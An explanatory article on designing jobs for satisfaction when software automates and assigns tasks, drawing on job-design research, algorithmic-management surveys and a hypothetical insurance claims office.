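# Designing work around job satisfaction when tasks are automated and assigned by algorithm

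## What a firm decides when it automates and assigns work

Work design means deciding which tasks make up a job and how much control the worker has over them. Managers have always done this when writing job descriptions or drawing up rotas, often without calling it work design. When a machine takes over some of the work in an office or a warehouse, somebody has to decide again what the people there will do, and in many firms software makes part of that decision.

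A task is a single piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as reading a form or phoning a customer. A job is the set of tasks that one person holds, along with the pay, hours and responsibilities attached to it. A work process is the chain of tasks that turns an input into a finished result, such as an insurance claim into a payment, and it usually runs through several people's jobs. Machines take over tasks but seldom a whole job at once, so automation often leaves people with jobs that contain a different mix of tasks. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs*, a paper from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, argues that the quality of such a job depends on how the tasks are recombined.

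### Dividing the work and handing it out

Task allocation involves two decisions. The firm decides which tasks go to machines and which person does each remaining task.

Dividing work between people and machines is a separate decision from assigning the remaining tasks, although one software project often settles both. A firm divides the work occasionally, when it buys or reconfigures a system, and the people who choose the system may never meet the people who will work with it. It assigns the remaining tasks throughout the day, claim by claim or parcel by parcel. The division limits what assignment can achieve, because nobody can be assigned a task that a machine already does.

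Either decision can make a job better or worse for the worker, whether in job satisfaction, meaningfulness or autonomy. Job satisfaction is how favourably a worker judges the job, and researchers usually measure it with a survey. The judgement covers the whole job, including pay and colleagues, so someone can enjoy a particular task and still be dissatisfied. Meaningful work is work that the person doing it sees as worthwhile and as partly their own achievement. A nurse may find the work meaningful and still be dissatisfied with the job because of the night shifts. Autonomy is freedom to decide what to do, how, when and in what order. Unlike satisfaction, autonomy is something a firm can change directly, for example by letting workers choose which file to open next.

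Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what managers did, such as assigning, scheduling or evaluating work. The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 uses, from allocating work schedules to keeping a performance leaderboard, and notes that the tools do not necessarily use AI. Even a simple program that gives the next claim in the queue to the next free handler counts.

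### One claims office, two kinds of job

A hypothetical claims office at a home insurer has eight handlers who each work seven hours a day. The firm has bought software that reads the claim forms and pays the simple claims without help. Each harder claim still takes an hour of staff time: ten minutes to check what the software read from the form, twenty minutes on the phone with the customer, and thirty minutes to judge what the damage is worth. The office therefore closes 56 of these claims a day.

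The software also assigns the work, and a setting controls how. Under one setting, it sends each step to a separate queue. Four people judge damage all day, between two and three are always on the phone, and one checks forms all day, 42 of them, with the next appearing as soon as she closes the last. Under the other setting, the software gives every handler seven whole claims in the morning, to take in any order. Each handler spends 70 minutes of the day checking forms, 140 on the phone and 210 judging damage, and knows by the evening what happened to each customer. The office closes 56 claims under either setting, but under the second the woman who checked forms has more varied work and a good deal more autonomy.

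In a real office, people who do one thing all day often get quicker at it. If the handlers in the queues worked a tenth faster, the office would close about 61 claims a day, five more than with the varied jobs. But when three people handle a claim, the second and third each have to read the file again. If each of the two handovers adds three minutes of rereading, the gain disappears and the office is back to 55 or 56 claims. The firm would have to measure which effect is larger in its own office.

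How the firm divides work between people and machines matters at least as much as the setting. If the firm had bought software that judges damage from photographs and left people to check its answers, it could not have assigned the judging to anyone, however it handed out the work. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) worry in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* that AI may automate many of the tasks people enjoy most and push them towards verifying outputs, which they may like less than creating them.

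Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that how a firm uses the software matters more than whether it has it. Bruegel's review of the research finds that the effects on jobs tend to be worse where software prescribes how people work than where it supports them. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern from a telephone survey of 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries. About 7% of workers, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, had software that both directed their work and tracked them physically, and this was associated with more stress and less autonomy. Another 9%, most often in finance and insurance, had software that monitored their activity on digital tools and evaluated them, and the researchers found no significant harm to their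 working conditions. These are correlations, and lorry drivers may well have had less freedom than bank clerks before either group worked with such software.

### Simon's question

In a 1973 article on applying information technology to the design of organisations, Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations and decision-making, asked whether there should be "a deliberate sacrifice of effectiveness and efficiency" so that work could be a rewarding and enjoyable part of life. More than fifty years later, Collins and colleagues quote the question at the start of their study as an early statement of the tradeoff managers now face with AI.

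Simon's question matters only when the two goals conflict. If rereading the files cancels the gain from specialising, the claims office can offer the varied jobs without closing fewer claims. If the office really does close five more claims a day with the queues, the firm has to decide whether better jobs for eight people are worth giving up those five claims. A firm that leaves the software on its default setting also makes this choice, but not as deliberately as Simon had in mind.

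Collins and colleagues explain that, under standard decision theory, a manager who cares only about outcomes should allocate work to maximize effectiveness or efficiency. This means giving each task to whichever person or machine will probably do it best, without considering how workers feel about their tasks.

Job satisfaction matters even to this manager once it affects outcomes. People who dislike their work may put in less effort, quit and leave the firm to find and train a replacement, or stay only for higher wages. Collins and colleagues recognise these possibilities and designed their experiment to exclude the effects of effort and quitting. They asked participants to play a manager choosing between a human worker and an AI, and told them that the accuracy figures already allowed for effort and that a different worker would do each task. Participants therefore had little business reason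 to care whether the worker enjoyed the task, but they still gave enjoyment some weight.

How far self-interest leads a firm to improve jobs depends a lot on the firm. Quits cost little where training takes a morning and many people apply. Unpleasant work raises wages only if workers can tell in advance what the job will be like and have somewhere else to go. Even a large cost can be hard for the people making the decision to see. The claims software counts closed claims by the hour, while the cost of a resignation appears months later in another department's budget, with nothing to connect it to the queue setting. A firm in that position may underestimate the case for better jobs. Other firms will have calculated correctly that better jobs would lose them money. For those firms, Simon's question is about what an employer owes its workers, which a better estimate of turnover costs won't settle.

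### How common the software is

Estimates of how much work software already assigns vary widely, mostly because surveys put different questions to different people.

The highest figures come from an OECD survey of managers, which covered 6,047 firms in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, and that mid-level managers answered for workplaces of 20 or more people. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey's closest category to task allocation is tools that instruct workers, which were reported by 90% of managers in the United States, 69% in the European countries and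 25% in Japan. This category is still broader than task allocation, because it includes shift schedules and task instructions as well as the allocation of activities and clients. The OECD attributes its high totals to its broad definition. A firm counts if it has just one such tool, even if the tool affects only a few of its staff.

Workers report much lower figures. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, from the EU agency that studies working conditions, finds that a computer program allocates tasks for 18% of EU employees and determines working hours for 10%. The data come from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. The threshold is fairly low, since Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts workers if a program does this to a large extent or to some extent. The survey of 70,000 people by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues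 found a similar share for tasks but a higher one for schedules. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a summary by the European Commission's research service, 21% of EU workers have their tasks allocated automatically and 24% their schedules. The share for tasks is much higher in Poland, at 40%.

According to two large surveys, one face to face and one by telephone, about one in five EU workers get at least some of their tasks from software. This share is a better guide to how many people's jobs are affected than the managers' figures, which show how many firms have at least one such tool and so could extend its use.

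Smaller firms seem to be at an earlier stage. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in October 2026. Of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed, 42% used AI or algorithmic management, and 30% of those users, or about one in eight of all the companies, applied it to logistics, planning and staff scheduling. Most users described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. So in most of these companies a person can still overrule the software, and many have yet to decide how they will use it.

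To account for satisfaction in those choices, a work designer has to find out which features of a job make it satisfying and how they affect output, and measure how workers value each task. The next step is to divide the tasks between people and machines, and to include satisfaction in the rule that assigns the people's tasks. Then the designer has to decide how much output to give up, how much say workers and managers keep over assignments, and how to test the design without harming anyone or breaking the law.

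## Job features that raise satisfaction, and what they do to output

The two settings in the claims office differ in variety, autonomy and whether a handler learns what happened to the customer. A firm that can change only some of these needs to know which ones workers care about and which ones reduce output. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly in factories and clerical offices, and they know much more about satisfaction than about output.

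### The job characteristics model

In the 1970s the American psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that five features of a job drive motivation and satisfaction. Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust (2001), in *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*, describe the theory as a widely accepted tool for dealing with unmotivated or dissatisfied staff. Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler (2025), in *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, quote the original definitions, which in plainer words are:

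- **Skill variety:** how many different skills the job calls for.
- **Task identity:** how far the worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work.
- **Task significance:** how much the job affects other people's lives or work.
- **Autonomy:** how free the worker is to schedule the work and choose how to do it.
- **Feedback:** how clearly the worker can tell, from doing the work itself, how well it is going.

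Hackman and Oldham thought these features worked through three psychological states. Variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes the worker feel responsible for the result, and feedback lets the worker know the result. The woman who checks 42 forms a day does work that matters to 42 customers, but she never hears whether a customer got the money, so she has little chance to feel that she helped.

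They combined the five features into one number, the motivating potential score:

score = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each feature gets a rating from 1 to 7, usually from a survey of the people in the job, so the score can range from 1 to 343.

Suppose a handler writes letters explaining the insurer's decisions to customers. She rates variety, identity and significance at 5 each, autonomy at 5 and feedback at 4, so the score is 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. The firm then automates the drafting and leaves her to check the letters. Variety and identity fall to 3 each. Significance rises to 6 because she is now the last person to see a letter before the customer. Autonomy falls to 3 because the software sets the order and wording of the letters. Feedback stays at 4. The first three ratings now average 4, so the score falls to 4 × 3 × 4 = 48.

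The drop in autonomy accounts for more of that loss than the automated drafting does. If the firm let her choose the order and rewrite letters as she saw fit, and autonomy went back to 5, the score would be 80 even if the machine still wrote every first draft.

The multiplication is the weakest part of the theory. Hackman and Oldham reasoned that a job with almost no autonomy or feedback cannot motivate anyone, however varied it is, so a very low rating on either should drag down the whole score. But researchers have generally found that the product predicts satisfaction no better than a plain sum of the five ratings. Multiplying also magnifies the errors in each rating and makes the result depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same two jobs would score 48 and 18, a fall of 63%, compared with 52% on the original scale. Adding the original ratings gives 24 and 19, a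 fall of 21%.

The two methods rank most jobs in the same order, but they disagree when one rating is near the bottom. A job rated 2 for autonomy and 7 for everything else has a sum of 30, well above that of the original letter-writing job, but its score of 98 is just below that job's score. Software that dictates every step can produce this kind of job, so a firm should look at the five ratings separately before trusting the sum or the score.

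Hackman and Oldham also expected these features to matter most to workers with a strong wish for challenge and learning, which they called growth need strength. Campion, Mumford and colleagues (2005), in *Work Redesign*, report that a pooled analysis of 28 studies supported this, although workers with little of that wish were still slightly more satisfied in richer jobs. They advise designing a job for the typical worker if many people will hold it, because the next person may want something else. That made sense when job descriptions lasted for years, but it is less convincing where software can assign different tasks to different people every day.

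### Pressure, colleagues and support

The five features leave out how demanding the job is. Robert Karasek, an American researcher on work and health, made this one of the two parts of his 1979 demands and control model. Demands are the amount and pace of work, and control is the worker's say over how to meet them. Karasek argued that high demands with little control cause strain, while high demands with plenty of control make a job active, meaning that people learn in it. A handler who can choose the order of her seven claims can make the difficult phone call while she is fresh. If the software sets the order, her workload is the same but she loses that way of coping with it.

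Job demands can also be more harmful in combination. Campion and colleagues describe a study of machine operators in which close attention and responsibility for costly mistakes together produced more psychological strain than other combinations of the two. Checking an AI's output for rare, expensive errors involves both demands. The job characteristics model counts the letter checker's rise in significance from 5 to 6 as an improvement, but in Karasek's terms it may be an added demand.

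Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people need autonomy, competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others), and that they are motivated from within when work meets those needs. Its main addition to the five features is relatedness. Two jobs can have the same five ratings even if one handler sits among friends and the other deals only with a screen.

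Hagger and Starr (2026) pooled workplace research on the theory and tested a model in which support from leaders helps to meet these needs, and meeting them is associated with better outcomes at work. They note that earlier studies consistently found such associations, though their size varied a lot. If the model is right, replacing a supervisor with software may reduce that support even if workers' tasks stay the same.

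### Correlations with satisfaction and with performance

Hundreds of studies have asked workers to describe their jobs and then compared the answers with satisfaction or performance. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987) reviewed nearly 200 of them and found that the job features correlated with both attitudes and behaviour. *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) is a larger meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of 259 studies covering 219,625 people.

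Knowt's *Integrating Motivational, Social, and Contextual Work Design Features*, a set of study notes on the 2007 paper, reports that the five features had an average correlation of 0.41 with job satisfaction, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.55 with satisfaction about opportunities to grow and 0.39 with internal motivation. A correlation of 0.41 is substantial for research of this kind. Differences in one feature are associated with about 17% of the variation in satisfaction (0.41 squared).

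Humphrey and colleagues also found that motivational features as a group, including these five, accounted for 34% of the variation in job satisfaction, and social features such as support from colleagues accounted for another 17%. For wanting to quit, motivational features accounted for 2% of the variation and social features for 24%. An employer who wants to improve jobs mainly to keep staff should therefore consider who people work with before considering variety.

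The evidence on performance is thinner. The motivational features accounted for 25% of the variation in subjective performance, which is someone's rating of how well the worker does rather than a count of finished work. According to Knowt's notes, Fried and Ferris had found that job features were more weakly related to performance and absence than to satisfaction, and by 2007 no study had related the social features to objective performance.

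None of these correlations establishes a cause. In most of the studies, the same person rated both the job and their own attitude, so someone who was in a good mood or liked the boss may have rated both higher. Managers also tend to give more varied work to people who are already doing well, and firms that design better jobs may also pay more. Finding out what a change in the job does requires making the change and measuring the results.

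### Why simple jobs can be faster

Industrial engineers narrowed jobs long before psychologists tried to enrich them. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer whose methods spread through factories after 1911, wanted managers to find the best way to do each task and have workers repeat it. Campion and colleagues call this the mechanistic approach and list its usual benefits as efficiency, easier staffing and less training.

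A person who only checks forms soon learns from repetition where the mistakes usually are. She also loses no time moving between the phone, the file and the calculator. If she leaves, the firm can train a replacement in a morning. The job also usually pays less because it requires fewer skills. The number of claims closed per hour reflects only the gain from practice and the time saved on switching. A firm that compares two designs by speed alone will therefore miss the savings on training and pay, which may be worth more to it.

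*Why Are Jobs Designed the Way They Are?* (2005), an economics paper, examines whether a firm should work out in advance exactly how to do a job or let workers decide as they go. Planning ahead makes sense when the work stays the same from day to day, because the firm can solve the problem once and give everyone the answer. The paper predicts that multiple tasks, discretion, skill and interdependence between tasks tend to occur in the same jobs, and its data broadly fit this prediction. So a firm that gives people seven whole claims to handle but uses software to set every step may get the worst of both designs, because it pays to train them across the whole process and then stops them using what they have learned.

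Autonomy can slow people down even when they like it. *The experimental effects of autonomy on performance* describes a laboratory study in which four groups of undergraduates did the same three-task job with different amounts of autonomy. More autonomy reduced the quantity of work and left the quality unchanged, although the researchers had expected it to improve performance. The conditions did not favor autonomy, because students doing an unfamiliar job for a short time have little chance to discover better methods. But a new hire on a claims desk is in much the same position, and may do better with a fixed procedure for the first few weeks.

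### Experiments in real workplaces

The closest precedent for the claims office is a set of clerical jobs at a large American financial services company. In *Interdisciplinary Examination of the Costs and Benefits of Enlarged Jobs*, Campion and McClelland (1991) studied a unit that processed paperwork for the company's sales offices. Coders applied rules to each file and wrote codes on it, and keyers typed the result into a computer. At five sites, managers merged the two jobs into one, called processor. Campion and McClelland then surveyed 80 managers and 377 people across 11 clerical jobs.

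Workers rated the merged job of processor at 3.92 out of 5 for motivating features, compared with 3.64 for coders and 3.71 for keyers. Differences across the measures averaged about half a standard deviation, which puts a typical processor above roughly 69% of the people in the separate jobs. Processors were less bored and thought they gave better customer service. They also needed more training, and their managers thought the merged job required more skill, responsibility and other things that raise pay. Neither workers nor managers reported that it was less efficient.

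That last result, though encouraging for anyone who wants to combine tasks, rests on opinion. The researchers measured efficiency with three survey questions rather than by counting files, and the managers barely agreed in their answers. The satisfaction result is also weak. Among the workers themselves, it passed only a lenient statistical test, and it almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for pay. Campion and McClelland argue that this adjustment may be too strict, because the bigger job probably led to the higher pay. Still, some processors may have been pleased mainly with their pay.

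The study has two strengths. It compared the merged job directly with its parts, and it collected job ratings from managers and analysts, who came from departments such as human resources, as well as from the people doing the jobs. When the researchers took the description of a job from one group and the satisfaction rating from another, the correlation between motivating features and satisfaction across the 11 jobs was still 0.73, which good moods alone can't explain. The corresponding correlation between motivating features and efficiency was 0.34, too small to distinguish from chance with so few jobs.

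Some offices had also added smaller duties to existing jobs. Phoning other offices for missing information had mostly benefits, but checking the quality of typed records had mostly drawbacks. Keyers who took on checking were more likely to catch errors, but they reported more mental overload and needed more skill and training. So when automation produces new checking work, adding a little of it to everyone's job won't necessarily make those jobs better.

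Two years later, in a 1993 follow-up that Campion and colleagues summarise, Campion and McClelland used data on more than 400 employees to distinguish two ways of making a job bigger. Adding tasks had brought mainly drawbacks, while requiring more knowledge, such as an understanding of the rules and procedures behind the work, had brought mainly benefits. Some changes that had pleased workers at first were by then associated with lower satisfaction. A firm that surveys its staff a month after a redesign could easily miss this.

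In a British study published in 1986, Toby Wall and colleagues followed a new factory where production workers ran their own groups, sharing out tasks and solving problems among themselves. The researchers compared them over about three years with workers in conventionally run jobs. The self-managing workers' satisfaction with the work itself rose and stayed up, but they were no more motivated or productive. The firm still saved money, because groups that manage themselves need fewer supervisors. This bears on Simon's question about sacrificing efficiency, since the firm cut its costs with jobs that people preferred.

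Other evidence comes from changes that firms did not make for the workers' sake. Campion and McClelland reviewed field studies of firms that had introduced new equipment or procedures, including *Effects of changes in job characteristics on work attitudes and behaviors* (Hackman, Pearce and Wolfe, 1978), on office automation. The changes generally had neutral or negative effects on motivating features and the attitudes that go with them. Campion and colleagues report that autonomy, skill use and workers' commitment to the firm fell at a manufacturer that introduced lean production, a system for standardising the flow of work. The difference in commitment took three years to appear.

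### Adding up the redesign studies

Knight and Parker (2019), in *How work redesign interventions affect performance*, reviewed 55 studies that measured performance before and after managers changed people's jobs. Performance improved in 39 studies, results were mixed in 14, and performance got worse in two. Thirty-eight of the 55 had a comparison group. Knight and Parker call the evidence "promising", one step below "strong", and find it most consistent for enriching individual jobs and for showing people whom their work helps.

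This result is better than many managers would expect, and better than Kelly found in a 1992 review. He concluded that redesign improved satisfaction but had no clear connection with performance. He suggested that the two have different causes, and that performance depends more on pay, goals and efficient methods.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count as performance. Knight and Parker include absence and the intention to leave, alongside sales, errors and managers' ratings. In one randomised study they cite, workers reported more variety and autonomy, and fewer quit or stayed away, but their supervisors saw no change in productivity. An employer may well welcome that outcome, but it would not mean more claims closed per day. Knight and Parker also considered only published, peer-reviewed articles, and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. Their tally gives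 the direction of the effects but not their size, so an employer cannot use it to work out whether better jobs would offset the five claims a day that faster specialists might gain.

It also does not establish why performance improved. In 22 of the 39 successful studies, workers also described their jobs as better afterwards, but only three tested whether the better jobs explained the better performance. In one of the three, a call-centre study by Holman and Axtell (2015), employees spent two days working out what was wrong with their jobs and how to fix it, and gained more control and more feedback. Both changes helped to explain why their supervisors then rated their work more highly. In a different study, where workers spent 90 minutes suggesting ideas, taking part made no difference.

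Knight and Parker find too little evidence to say whether more autonomy improves the performance of self-managing groups. *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat* (2022), a meta-analysis of team autonomy, starts from the same inconsistency in earlier studies. Circumstances seem to explain some of this inconsistency. Morgeson, Johnson and colleagues followed a firm as it moved to partly self-managing teams and found that people put in more effort, used more of their skills and solved more problems, but that the gains depended on the setting. According to Knight and Parker, performance improved only where the firm's systems for reward, feedback and information were poor. The teams were compensating for those systems, so a better-managed firm would have had less to gain.

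*Job design, employment practices and well-being*, a review of 33 intervention studies, finds inconsistent evidence that deliberately redesigning jobs improves workers' well-being. Results were more promising when workers were trained to improve their own jobs, or when redesign was combined with training or with wider changes in how the firm treats its staff. Taken with the correlations, this suggests that firms often promise better jobs but don't deliver them. In several of the projects in Knight and Parker's review, managers would not give up control.

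### When richer jobs are not slower

Autonomy helps more when work is unpredictable. Knight and Parker describe two studies, also by Wall and colleagues, of operators who were allowed to fix faults on their own machines. Downtime fell because the operators did not have to wait for an engineer, and they learned what caused the faults. The improvement was larger on machines with frequent and varied faults than on reliable ones.

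The same reasoning applies in the claims office. When the software misreads a form, a handler who also has the phone and the authority to correct the file can fix the error without passing it on. With separate queues, the checker sends the file to a caller, who may send it back. If misreadings are rare and all of one kind, a specialist will probably be quicker. The firm can tell which case applies by counting the claims that return to an earlier queue.

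Combining steps can also remove work. At one of Campion and McClelland's five sites, processors began coding and keying each file in a single pass, whereas previously two people had to go through it. But some workers elsewhere split their bigger jobs up again and did one subtask at a time in batches. They may have done this out of habit or because they found it faster. Workers also told the researchers that managers had sometimes enlarged jobs in the past, then narrowed them again when the workload rose.

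Some features cost less than others. Campion and colleagues explain that the costs of a richer job come mostly from its mental demands, so more autonomy and skill use tend to require more training and higher pay, while more feedback and support from colleagues mostly do not. In a passage quoted by the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, Humphrey and colleagues report that autonomy and social support were their two best predictors of job satisfaction, and that only autonomy came with those extra costs.

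Raising task significance can also take little effort. In one of the experiments with fundraising callers that Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) report, new callers whom the researchers had connected to the people who benefit from the money earned twice as many pledges in their first week as a control group. Pledges are a direct measure of output, and the callers' tasks had not changed. Knight and Parker caution that studies of this kind come from work that helps people in the community, and that nurses or doctors who already see distressed patients all day may not need reminding. A form checker at an insurer has much less contact with the people her work helps. Sending her a note each evening listing the customers who had received their money would take almost none of her time.

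Morgeson and Campion looked in 2002 at whether a redesign could reduce the conflict between satisfaction and efficiency. As Campion and colleagues report, the pair advised deciding which few results matter, looking for several designs that would achieve them, and aiming for a balance between motivating and efficient features. They recommended working with task clusters, the smallest groups of related tasks that one person would normally do together and recognise as a natural piece of work. Ten to 15 clusters describe most jobs, while a list of single tasks may run to 200 or 300 items, too many to compare sensibly.

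The quality of a job depends on how its tasks are grouped as well as on the tasks themselves. Wong and Campion (1991), in *Development and Test of a Task Level Model of Motivational Job Design*, had analysts rate the individual tasks in 67 jobs and asked 188 people who held those jobs to rate their jobs as a whole. Jobs made of motivating tasks were only modestly more motivating. Dependence between tasks also helped up to a point, after which more of it made the job worse. Software that scores each task for satisfaction and adds up the scores over a day would not account for this dependence. It would score checking one customer's form and then judging another customer's damage the same as doing both for one customer, although only the latter gives the handler a whole claim.

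## Measuring how workers value each task

An allocation algorithm can account for satisfaction only if it has a number for how each worker feels about each task. The claims office has eight handlers and three kinds of task, so it needs 24 numbers. A survey about the whole job is quick, but it doesn't show how workers feel about phone calls as opposed to form checking. Methods that measure each task separately take longer or work only where workers have had some choice of tasks.

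### Surveys of the whole job

In *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, Hackman and Oldham (1974) tested the job characteristics model's questionnaire on 658 employees in 62 jobs. It takes up to 25 minutes, or about ten in a short form. Workers first describe the job as objectively as they can, answering three questions on each of the five features, and later say how satisfied they are with it. A maintenance job that Hackman and Oldham use as an example scored 260 for motivating potential, and a bank's back-office cheque-processing job scored 30. The average was about 125.

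Many firms will want something shorter. *Job Diagnostic Survey (JDS)*, a page on the psychologist Paul Spector's website, notes that most users keep only the 15 questions on the five features. For overall satisfaction, QIC-WD's *Job Satisfaction*, a guide for people who manage child welfare staff, recommends a three-question scale.

Managers can't fill in the survey for their staff. The typical correlation between supervisors' and workers' descriptions of the same jobs was 0.51. It was 0.07 for how much feedback managers and colleagues give, which supervisors rated at 5.1 out of 7 and workers at 3.9.

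Hackman and Oldham also warn against using the survey to diagnose one person's job, because a single set of answers is too unreliable. They recommend averaging the answers of at least five people who do the same work. They call the survey "readily fakable", prefer anonymous answers, and advise against using it to place people in jobs unless workers trust their managers to an unusual degree. Assigning tasks is a kind of placement, and it requires knowing who gave which answers. The claims office could therefore survey all eight handlers under each of its two settings and compare the averages, but it should not use the answers to decide who makes the phone calls.

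### Ratings of single tasks

Taber and Alliger (1995), in *A task‐level assessment of job satisfaction*, asked 573 employees how long each task in their jobs took, how important and complex it was, how much attention and autonomy it involved, and how much they enjoyed it. These answers only partly predicted satisfaction with the job as a whole, which fits the evidence that the grouping of tasks matters too. Taber and Alliger call the method "cumbersome". A worker whose job had 12 task clusters would have to answer the six questions for each cluster, giving 72 answers in all.

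Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, took the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them consider worthless, and applied it to tasks. They recruited 202 workers in the United States online and asked them to rate five statements about each task from 1 to 5, for example that the task feels pointless, or that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it. The study covered 171 mostly computer-based tasks from 22 occupations. Each person rated only tasks they knew well, about three on average, which gave 620 ratings. The answers to the five statements were consistent enough (Cronbach's alpha of 0.877, where 1 is perfect) for the researchers to combine them into one score.

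The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted an AI to do it. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point increase in the desire to hand the task over, on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement, by 0.22 points per standard deviation. Scores varied within jobs. For example, one nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording vital signs less meaningful.

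For a work designer, this is useful evidence that a few questions can separate the tasks people would gladly give up from those they want to keep. It is weaker evidence about what to automate. As in the older job surveys, the same people gave both sets of answers, so their general mood may explain part of the link. Nobody tested their judgments about whether an AI could manage with little help. A task can also feel pointless and still be necessary. Drafting legal documents scored among the more pointless tasks, but Ghia and colleagues warn that such work may serve compliance or accountability.

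*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 202 workers and 171 tasks, so it is not independent confirmation, but it adds separate questions on whether a task is satisfying, feels worthwhile, lets the worker decide how to do it, and gives a sense of accomplishment. Across the whole survey, people who knew the same task well typically differed by about one point out of five, so a firm that fills in missing ratings with an average or a language model's prediction will often be wrong by about a point for a particular person.

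### Comparing tasks instead of scoring them

People can also say which of two tasks they would rather do, which avoids the problem that one person's 4 on a rating scale may be another's 3. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven online experiments with 100 people each, in which some participants gave scores and others picked the higher of two items. Picking was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven. When participants judged distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with picking and 46% with scoring.

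Unlike most of those questions, how much someone likes a task has no right answer. The closest experiment to a matter of taste was about advertising taglines, where "error" meant disagreement with other people. The error rates were 29% and 31%, although picking still took about a quarter less time, partly because choosing from a pair takes one answer and scoring both items takes two.

To turn choices into numbers, statisticians often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each task a value, v, and assumes that the chance of picking task A over task B depends only on the difference between their values:

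P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(vB − vA))

If a handler would pick phone calls over form checking three times out of four, the model gives phone calls a value about 1.1 higher than form checking. Adding 10 to both values would not change the prediction, so comparisons alone are not enough to tell whether she likes both tasks or hates both.

The number of pairs also grows quickly, from three for three tasks to 66 for 12 task clusters. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, suggest starting with quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and then comparing the items that are close. They tested this in simulations, for picking the best few items from a large pool, but the same order would suit a work designer. Asking a handler to choose between two tasks she has already said she dislikes is of little use unless she has to do one of them.

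### Shift workers who modelled their own preferences

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, tried both ranking and comparing with 25 shift workers, most of them in fast food or retail. The workers first answered nine questions about each of their tasks, on topics such as stress, social contact and independence, and then ranked the tasks. For schedules, they chose the features that mattered to them, such as total hours or having the same days each week, and said how important each one was. They then chose between pairs of schedules about 28 times. Software estimated each feature's importance from those choices, and the workers decided whether the estimates or their original answers described them better. They repeated these steps, with about 34 comparisons, to model which colleague should get a shift.

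Workers differed a lot in which tasks they liked. Of the 18 people who did cashier work, six liked it most of all their tasks, five liked it least and seven put it in between. One enjoyed solving customers' problems, and another found rude customers stressful. An algorithm that used the average score for cashier work would have been wrong about most of them.

On choices that the software had not learned from, the schedule models predicted the right schedule only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models of fair allocation were right 84% of the time, probably because people agreed more. Most put reliability and performance first, then need. Even so, 15 of the 25 workers preferred the learned schedule model to the importance they had stated themselves. The workers paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy figure. A firm should therefore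 test a model on new choices before using it to assign anything, even if the worker has approved it.

The workers found the exercise useful in itself. One first cared most about total hours, then realised that working only on weekdays mattered more to her, and planned to tell her manager. Another said his manager kept scheduling him on days he had said he was unavailable, and thought everybody would probably be happier with the software. A healthcare worker still wanted a person to decide, even at a cost to the company, because a person has empathy.

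The three managers, all in fast food, drew up schedules by hand and kept track of preferences in a phone note, a handwritten file, or conversations and emails. They welcomed the extra information but knew they couldn't satisfy everyone. All three would rotate whose preferences came first, and they leaned towards satisfying everyone equally rather than maximizing total satisfaction. Nobody in the study worked a schedule based on the models, so the study provides evidence about how to collect preferences but not about whether using them makes people happier.

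### Asking during the day

All these methods rely on memory, and a handler asked on Friday may remember one furious customer better than thirty polite ones. Experience sampling reduces this problem by asking people a few times a day what they are doing and how they feel about it.

Four prompts a day per worker, at 30 seconds each, would take the claims office 16 minutes of staff time a day, about a quarter of the time one claim takes, plus any time lost to the interruptions. Ratings of rarer tasks would build up slowly. In the varied jobs, a handler spends a sixth of the day checking forms, so after 20 working days and 80 prompts she would have rated checking only about 13 times. In the separate queues, the woman who checks forms would rate only that task.

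People also tend to ignore prompts when they are busiest, which may hide the worst moments. A feeling can carry over from one task to the next, so if handlers always check a form straight after a difficult call, checking will look worse than it is. Varying the prompt times helps with neither problem if the tasks always come in the same order.

### Inferring preferences from what people pick

A firm could instead record which tasks people choose, which costs almost nothing and requires no survey. But under the claims office's queue setting, workers make no choices to record. Lee and colleagues asked workers directly because they had so little behaviour to learn from.

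Workers' choices are also hard to interpret. A claims handler who can choose the order of tasks may start with a difficult phone call just to get it over with. Another may take the easy claims first to meet a target. Software that treats the first pick as the favourite would give the first handler more of those difficult calls. Letting handlers sometimes swap tasks, with no effect on their pay or targets, would provide better evidence of what they prefer.

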